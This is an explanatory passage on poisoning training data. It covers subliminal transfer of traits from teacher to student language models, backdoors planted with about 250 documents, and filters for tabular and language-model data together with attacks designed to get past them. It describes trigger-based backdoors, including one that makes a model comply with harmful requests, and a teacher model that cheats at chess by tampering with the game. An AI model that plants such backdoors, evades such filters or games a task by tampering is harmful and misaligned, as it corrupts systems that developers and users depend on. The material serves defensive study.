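An answer may contain only whole numbers from 0 to 999, with correct separators, and no more numbers than the prompt requested. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original filter removed 23–38% of the number data. The filter still leaves an attacker plenty of choice, because there are 10^30 different answers with ten numbers.

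As a control, the researchers train another student on numbers that the same model generates without the instruction. Both training sets contain only permitted numbers, so a consistent difference between the students must come from the teacher's trait.

Vo and colleagues used a looser rule that allows digits, spaces, commas, full stops and hyphens in any quantity. Their teacher models had been fine-tuned to prefer owls. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested preferences for several animals, including wolves, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The table shows results from all three studies for Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model with freely available parameters.

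| Study | What the model names | Comparison model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Weijden and colleagues | Trump, as a politician | 0.06% (control student) | 78% |
| Nief and colleagues | wolf | 8.9% (before fine-tuning) | 50.4% |
| Vo and colleagues | owl | 0% (before fine-tuning) | 55.6% |

These are some of the larger effects. The wolf figure comes from the best of several training settings. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers because many of those teachers' answers passed the filter. They also let each student write the numbers for the next student. After ten generations, the students still mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers.

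The numbers themselves show little sign of the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's sequences from the control sequences, and it reached a ROC AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The students' behaviour was more revealing. When the researchers asked Qwen students for a favourite animal, the share of valid answers fell from about 99% to about 50%.

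When the researchers repeated the experiment with numbers from 10 to 99 and from 0 to 9, the effect grew as the range shrank for every animal except the panda. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that a small set of numbers concentrates the teacher's signal in fewer tokens. With linear classifiers, by contrast, tighter limits reduced the damage.

### Models and traits with little or no transfer

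The same replication found almost no effect in Ministral 8B and a smaller effect in Google's Gemma than in Qwen. Qwen students even named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Training on chess moves also transferred preferences, but generally less well than training on numbers. The chess filter checked the notation but not whether moves were legal, and the researchers think illegal moves may have added noise.

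Other studies found similar variation. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of an owl-loving teacher named the owl in 9% of their answers, while students of a crimson-loving teacher named crimson in 65%. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1.

This variation depends partly on what researchers measure. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) tested five open models, including Llama 3.1, in October 2026 and measured how much the probability of each of 30 possible answers rose. Related traits tended to rise together in every setting. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than the probability of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A test that only counts how often a student names emerald would miss this effect. However, an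 answer can still be very unlikely after a large relative gain.

Whether a student shows a trait can also depend on the system message. Nief and colleagues' wolf students named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the system message used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without a system message. Vo and colleagues found that their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls without the training system message, although the students' internal activations were still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. A developer who tests a model with only one system message could therefore miss a trait that another message would bring out.

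### Explanations for the transfer

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the shared starting point of teacher and student. A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ_T. For a given input, let the matrix J contain the rates at which the outputs change with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

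Δ_S = η · JᵀJ · Δ_T

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_S · Δ_T = η · ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input, so a training step on number sequences can move the student towards parameters that also make it prefer owls. The argument applies only to small changes and cannot be used to predict how strong the trait will be. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, so the same step may not bring it closer to the teacher.

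In line with this theory, Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that starting from the same model helps transfer but is not necessary. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students did so, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When they differed in both starting parameters and the order of the pretraining data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

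Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a more specific mechanism. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. The instruction to love an animal works much like a steering vector, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates. Cancelling the student's vector removed more than half of the trait. The theory also predicts some failures of subliminal learning. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector did not make the model prefer the animal, and subliminal learning did not occur either.

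Nief and colleagues instead regard the effect as an artefact of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect peaked at an intermediate add-on size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did find it without LoRA in Pythia-160M, but LoRA may well matter in larger chat models.

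Researchers also disagree about which feature of the numbers carries the trait. Under one early theory, certain numbers are linked to certain animals, so making a number more likely also makes its linked animal more likely. Blank and colleagues report that the effect persisted when Schrodi and colleagues excluded the linked numbers from training. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to positions where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers.

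Tang and colleagues tested whether number frequencies alone are enough to produce the transfer. They replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher began an answer with it. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo, another open model. In the original study, shuffling the numbers across all answers sharply reduced the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. A check on number frequencies would therefore miss much of the signal in some models.

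*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes the transfer to accidental links between unrelated concepts in a model's parameters. Adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's parameters strengthened the transfer, which supports this explanation but does not rule out the others.

### Accidental transfer and deliberate use

Subliminal learning normally happens by accident, when a developer trains one model on another's output and the second model picks up a trait from the first. It becomes data poisoning only if someone deliberately uses a teacher model to write training records for a model they want to change. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a potential route for poisoning.

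Researchers have deliberately transferred harmful behaviour in the laboratory. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models a backdoor that made them answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained student models on about 90,000 of the teachers' number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, and never on prompts with a male name or no name.

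In another experiment, the teacher cheated in a chess game that a model can win only by tampering with it. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. For students of teachers without this tendency, the rate was at most 7.3%, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the increase.

These students learned from both the written numbers and the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position. An outsider who submits text records cannot supply these probabilities. With the numbers alone, the backdoor needed 4.5 million sequences, and the student answered in French on at most 17.0% of prompts with a female name.

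An attacker would face other obstacles too. The teacher wrote all the fine-tuning data in these experiments, so α was 100%. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. The attack would work best if the attacker had a copy of the developer's starting model, which is easy to get only if that model is public. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and do not claim that such transfer matters in commercial training. None of these studies reports an attack on a model in public use.

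Ordinary text may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. Tang et al. cite 2026 work by Draganov et al. and by Aden-Ali et al., who used filtered prose to transfer preferences between model families.

### Backdoors from a fixed number of documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor with far fewer records if the poisoned documents can contain both the trigger and the unwanted behaviour. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more documents to poison a larger model, because larger models train on more data.

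In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

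The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with a passage from a genuine document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, which is how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

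With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the backdoor was no weaker when the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. One likely reason is that clean text does not contain the trigger, however much of it there is. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

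Tests of other behaviours gave similar results. The researchers continued training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even though their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records made little difference to the number of poisoned records needed. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed.

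The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. More complex behaviours, such as an AI agent acting harmfully in particular situations, may need more. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally add before release, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

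### Text filters for the poisoned documents

The gibberish documents would pass a rule on file format or length, but simple text filters might catch many of them. Souly and colleagues did not test any, so this is a matter of reasoning. They drew the random tokens from a vocabulary that covers many languages. Suppose a developer builds an English dataset with a list of permitted characters, and only 1% of the tokens in that vocabulary contain a forbidden character. The chance that a passage of 400 random tokens contains at least one is

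1 − 0.99^400 = 98%

For a multilingual dataset, a filter based on perplexity could work better, because random tokens are very hard to predict. It would have to score each part of a document separately, since the genuine opening lowers the document's average perplexity. It would also flag some genuine material, such as tables of codes or badly scanned pages.

A developer could also search for rare phrases that appear in a few hundred documents, but this would return many harmless phrases, such as product names and copyright notices.

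These filters depend on the poisoned documents containing gibberish. Documents that teach a model to switch to German can consist of fluent English and German, and a record that teaches it to comply with harmful requests can contain a well-written question and answer. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 attack by Bouaziz and colleagues in which the model learned a response that appeared nowhere in the training data, so searching the data for that response would find nothing.

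## Further checks that catch some in-range poison

A record that passes the format and range checks can still contradict itself, come from a suspicious source or lie far from similar records. The simplest further check uses only the record itself. Others also use the sender's identity, verified examples or statistics from the whole dataset.

### Rules across fields

Suppose the lender adds each borrower's years of employment, from 0 to 60, to its table. An 18-year-old with 30 years of employment passes the range check, because both values are permitted. A rule across fields compares them. If nobody starts work before the age of 16, then

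years employed ≤ age − 16

The ranges alone allow 83 × 61 = 5,063 combinations of age and employment. The rule leaves 3,352 of them, about a third fewer.

The rule weakens an attack only if it excludes the records that the attacker wants. For example, a linear classifier's score might fall by 0.02 per year of age and rise by 0.03 per year of employment. Within the ranges, an 18-year-old with 60 years of employment has the highest score and a 100-year-old who has never worked has the lowest, a gap of 3.44. The rule excludes the 18-year-old, so the highest score is now that of a 76-year-old with 60 years of employment, and the gap falls to 2.28. If age raised the score as well, the two extreme records would be a 100-year-old with 60 years of employment and an 18-year-old with none. Both satisfy the rule, so it would not reduce the gap.

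An attacker who knows the rule can invent a 48-year-old with 30 years of employment instead. A computer search can also move each record to the nearest one that obeys the rule, as it does for range limits. The rule affects backdoor triggers even less, because a trigger can be a rare but possible combination, such as the earlier one of a car loan, an income of 40,000 and an age of 30.

### Limits on records per contributor

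A range check caps the influence of each record, and a limit per contributor caps the number of records. If an attacker controls k accounts, each account may supply at most m records, and the final training set has N records, then

α ≤ k · m / N

Suppose one broker forged all 50 of the fake records in the earlier table, which also contains 950 genuine ones. If the lender accepts at most ten records per broker, ten forged records remain among 960, and α falls from 5% to about 1%. With an income limit of 500,000 and a genuine average of 45,000, the broker can then raise the average income by about 4,700 instead of 22,750.

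A broker can defeat this limit by opening false accounts, which raises k. With five accounts, the broker can submit all 50 records again. Liao and colleagues quote a price of $0.03 for a phone-verified Google account, so the four extra accounts would cost $0.12. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the identity check prevents false accounts. A lender can ask every broker for a business licence, but a website that learns from anonymous reviews has no comparable check.

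The limit also discards genuine data. An honest broker with 200 loans would lose 190 of them. The limit does not stop attacks that need very few records, such as the single mislabelled copy that changed almost every prediction of a random forest in Alparslan's tests.

### Signed provenance

Provenance is the documented history of a piece of data. OWASP recommends recording the origin and version of each dataset, its hash, and the people or suppliers responsible for it. A supplier can also sign each record's hash with a private key, and the lender verifies the signature with the matching public key.

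If an employee changes a label from "no" to "yes" after the supplier has signed the record, the hash no longer matches the signature. This mismatch exposes the false label from the first section, which no rule on values could detect.

A valid signature, like a matching hash, does not prove that a record is true, because a dishonest broker can sign an invented loan. OWASP lists false provenance claims and compromised suppliers among the method's limits.

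Marking whole sources as trusted or untrusted is a cruder option. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested such marks on the stored memories of AI agents, not on training data. The researchers planted conversations that asserted false answers to 120 questions, and marked these conversations as coming from an untrusted channel. True statements from that channel would have received the same mark. Similarly, if a lender marks a broker as untrusted, the mark also applies to data from the broker's honest customers.

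A record's arrival date can also help. Koh and colleagues describe a 2008 method by Cretu and colleagues that assumes an attack will affect only short periods within a long history of data. An attacker who adds a few records every month would violate that assumption.

### Comparison with trusted records

If the lender has verified some loans against bank statements, it can use them to judge the rest. One method, Reject on Negative Impact, trains one model on the trusted records and another on the trusted records plus one new record. It rejects the new record if the two models differ significantly. But one loan hardly changes a logistic regression trained on several hundred others, so poisoned records may pass individually even if they do serious harm together.

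Another method, by Paudice and colleagues, measures how far a new record lies from its nearest trusted neighbours. It does not use the distances between new records, so poisoned records cannot make each other look normal.

Koh and colleagues point out that trusted data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a developer with enough of it could train on it alone. They regard it as an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without also excluding genuine records of kinds it doesn't contain. A poisoned record in the trusted set can be especially harmful.

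Han and colleagues argue that developers should also keep the poisoned records they find, because investigations produce both clean and poisoned examples and most defences use only the clean ones. This works best if the next attack resembles the last one, but attackers have good reason to change their methods.

### The sphere rule and the slab rule

Outlier filters need no verified records. Two of the simplest compare each record with the mean of its class, which is the group of records with the same label. Let μ_y be the mean input of the class with label y. The sphere rule keeps a record with input x only if

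‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

where r_y is the largest distance that the rule allows. The slab rule considers only the direction that separates the two classes. With μ_yes and μ_no as the two class means, it keeps a record only if

|(μ_yes − μ_no) · (x − μ_y)| ≤ s_y

where s_y is again a limit. The developer usually chooses both limits so that each rule removes a fixed share of the records, such as the most distant 5% of each class.

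Suppose the lender rescales income and age so that both permitted ranges run from 0 to 10. Borrowers who repaid have a mean of (7, 5) and those who did not have a mean of (3, 5). The sphere limit is 3 and the slab limit is 8. An attacker submits four records with the label "no":

| Income, age | Distance from the "no" mean | Slab value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9) | 8.1 | 28 | fails both rules |
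| (7, 5) | 4.0 | 16 | fails both rules |
| (5.5, 5) | 2.5 | 10 | fails the slab rule |
| (4.9, 5) | 1.9 | 7.6 | passes both rules |

All four records pass the range check. The first lies near a corner of the permitted range, where poison has the most leverage. The second looks like a typical borrower who repaid, and fails the further rules only because its false label places it in the wrong class. These rules therefore stop an attacker who uses extreme values or flips the labels of typical records. The fourth record passes them but has less influence on the model.

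The slab rule matters most when there are many inputs. Ordinary variation in thousands of word counts adds up to a large distance, so the sphere has to be large. An attacker could then move a poisoned record the full radius in the one direction that separates the classes. In tests by Koh and colleagues with one poisoned record per 100 genuine ones, an attack raised the error on the Dogfish image dataset to 8% without the slab rule and 5% with it.

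### Attacks designed to pass the filters

The main challenge to outlier filters comes from the same study. Koh and colleagues built attacks to pass five filters, each of which removed 5% of the records in each class:

| Filter | Records it removes | How the attack passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | far from the class mean | limits the distance |
| Slab | far from the class mean along the line between the classes | limits the slab value |
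| Loss | fitted badly by a model trained on all the data | places poison close together, or requires a low loss |
| SVD | outside the main directions in which the data vary | places poison close together |
| Nearest neighbours | far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | places poison close together |

The loss filter resembles TRIM, and the SVD filter uses the same branch of mathematics as spectral signatures. The attacker knows the genuine training data, the test data and the training method, but not which filter the developer will use, so the poison has to pass all five filters.

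Placing poisoned records close together can defeat filters that score a record by its distance to its neighbours. If an attacker puts six records at one remote point, each has five neighbours at distance zero and passes the nearest-neighbour filter. A group of records also affects the model's fit more than a single record does, so the group's loss falls. A check for duplicates would find exact copies, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each.

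An attacker can cluster the poison without weakening it. Koh and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression and SVMs with two classes, an attacker who can produce a model with many different poisoned records can also produce it with copies of just two, one from each class. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and that any point between two permitted points is also permitted, as is the case for the sphere and the slab. It also allows fractional copies, so a real attack may only approximate the same model.

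The sphere and slab rules are harder to fool this way, because a small group of records hardly moves a class mean. The attacker therefore treats their limits as constraints in the search for poison. The two strongest attacks have three steps:

1. Add some test records with flipped labels to the genuine data and train a model on the mixture. This produces a target model with a high error that the developer's own training might plausibly reach.
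2. Search for poisoned records that push training towards the target model, and allow only positions inside the sphere and the slab. Also require a low loss under the target model, so that the loss filter will accept the records if the attack works.
3. Round the word counts to whole numbers and add the records to the training data.

The KKT attack carries out the second step by making the gradients of the poisoned and genuine records cancel, as the later attack by Lu and colleagues does. The min-max attack adapts the algorithm from *Certified Defenses*, which collects the permitted records with the highest loss. The influence attack has no target model and searches step by step, like the attack on regression by Jagielski and colleagues.

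Rounding word counts to whole numbers can move a poisoned email farther from the mean of its class, so the sphere rule might reject it. To keep the average count unchanged, the attack rounds a count of 0.1 up to 1 with a probability of 10% and down to 0 otherwise. Suppose a poisoned email has a count of 0.1 for each of 1,000 words that do not occur in the average email of its class. Its distance from the mean is √(1,000 × 0.01), or about 3.2. After rounding, about 100 words have a count of 1, and the distance is about 10.

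Koh and colleagues solved this by limiting the expected squared distance after rounding instead of the distance before it. They also repeated each rounded record two or three times, because rounding scatters the records and makes them easier for the other filters to find.

With 3 poisoned records per 100 genuine ones (α of about 2.9%), the attacks had these effects on an SVM:

| Attack | Error on Enron emails | Time to reach 17% error on Enron | Error on IMDB reviews |
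|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | – | 12% |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

Each error under attack is the lowest that any of the five filters achieved. Removing the SVD and nearest-neighbour filters from the test would not have made the attacks more effective. The influence attack had no noticeable effect on MNIST 1–7, where the classes are well separated. On Dogfish, it raised the error from 1% to 8%.

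The loss function partly explains why so little poison does so much damage. The hinge loss has no upper bound, so one badly fitted record can count for more than many small errors. If training could instead directly find the model with the fewest errors, poison could add at most α/(1 − α) to the error on the genuine training records, which is 3 points here. Finding that model is computationally hard, however, and Koh and colleagues suggest bounded loss functions as a possible compromise.

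### How much the attacker has to know

Filters work better against less careful attackers. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters. An older version of the influence attack could not raise the error on the Enron dataset above 10%, and flipping labels alone was much less effective than the new attacks.

Few outsiders know a company's training data, test data and training method. The researchers tested part of this objection by giving the attacker the genuine data but wrong information about the method. In one test the developer stopped training after a single pass through the data, and in another used a different loss function. The attacks remained effective against four filters, but the loss filter now reduced the damage significantly.

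Computing power is a weaker obstacle, since the KKT attack took less than half a minute on two processor cores. But it applies to linear models, for which training has a single best solution. The researchers warn that poison computed for a neural network might fail if the developer trains with a different random seed. Some poisoned records could also look strange to a human reader, because their word counts may not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

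Koh and colleagues doubt that even a perfect model of genuine data could stop an attacker from shifting the dataset's statistics. If incomes follow a bell curve, for example, an attacker who sets 3% of them to two standard deviations above the mean raises the average by 0.06 standard deviations, although no single record looks suspicious. Yang and colleagues likewise consider distance-based filters easy to break, because these filters rely on poison lying far from the genuine data.

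### False rejections in combined filters

Using several filters together makes evasion harder, but each may reject different genuine records, so the losses add up as they do with limits on many features. Three independent filters that each reject 5% of genuine records together reject about 14%.

One way to limit the loss is to require several signals to agree. *TraceGuard* (2026) combines six measurements to find poisoned pairs of images and captions. In a test on data without poison, where every rejection is a mistake, it removed 5–10% of each collection from a single source, but 20% of an equal mixture of three collections. Within the mixture, it rejected about 6% of the pairs from one source and 41% of those from another. Some clean pairs ranked as suspicious on several measurements at once, so requiring agreement did not prevent false rejections.

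This suggests that the lender should test any filter separately on each broker's verified records. A filter with an acceptable average removal rate could still remove most of the loans from a broker with unusual customers.

Han and colleagues cite similar problems with filters that use no verified examples. Meta-Sift tested five criteria for finding clean images in CIFAR-10, and none was precise enough. Several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

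Filters can also miss poison in language-model data because it may not be visible in the text. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences on poisoned prompts and answers, including one that rewrote every answer with another language model. In the setting most favourable to the defence, the developer knew exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to achieve. The researchers also removed 10% of the records at random to show how much of a filter's effect comes from having less data. They concluded that poisoning can survive defences of this kind.

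OWASP recommends two thresholds for how unusual a record is. The developer removes records above the higher threshold and investigates those between the two. This keeps some rare, valid records but requires more manual work.

### A layered check on the loan table

Suppose the lender buys 1,000 genuine past loans from 20 honest firms, 50 from each. Each firm supplies the labels and signs its records. The lender accepts at most 60 records per firm. The data also contain 160 poisoned records:

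- 10 have an age written as text.
- 10 have an income of 42,000,000.
- 10 describe an 18-year-old with 30 years of employment.
- 100 come from one dishonest firm and carry the earlier backdoor trigger with the label "yes".
- 10 come from an employee who added them under an honest firm's name, without a valid signature.
- 20 come from a second dishonest firm and combine an income of 480,000 with the label "no".

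For simplicity, we assume that only the outlier filter rejects genuine records, and that the sphere and slab rules together remove 5% of the records they receive.

| Check | Poisoned records removed | Poisoned records left | Genuine records left | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 160 | 1,000 | 13.8% |
| Format | 10 with text as age | 150 | 1,000 | 13.0% |
| Range | 10 with an income of 42,000,000 | 140 | 1,000 | 12.3% |
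| Across fields | 10 with impossible employment | 130 | 1,000 | 11.5% |
| 60 records per firm | 40 of the 100 with the trigger | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Signature | 10 added by the employee | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Sphere and slab | 20 with an income of 480,000 | 60 | 966 | 5.8% |

The last filter removes 54 records, of which 34 are genuine. The 60 poisoned records that remain are all backdoor records from the first dishonest firm. They have ordinary values and valid signatures. The backdoor in the earlier example needed only ten such records. If the firm had split its 100 records between two registered companies, all of them would have passed.

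The lender can still check a random sample against bank statements. If it checks 50 of the 1,026 remaining records, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one invented loan. If it finds one, it can use the signature to identify the firm that supplied the record, then remove the firm's other 59 records.

This works because the attacker needed many records from the same source. If an honest firm's records contained one false label, the same sampling would pick it only about 5% of the time.
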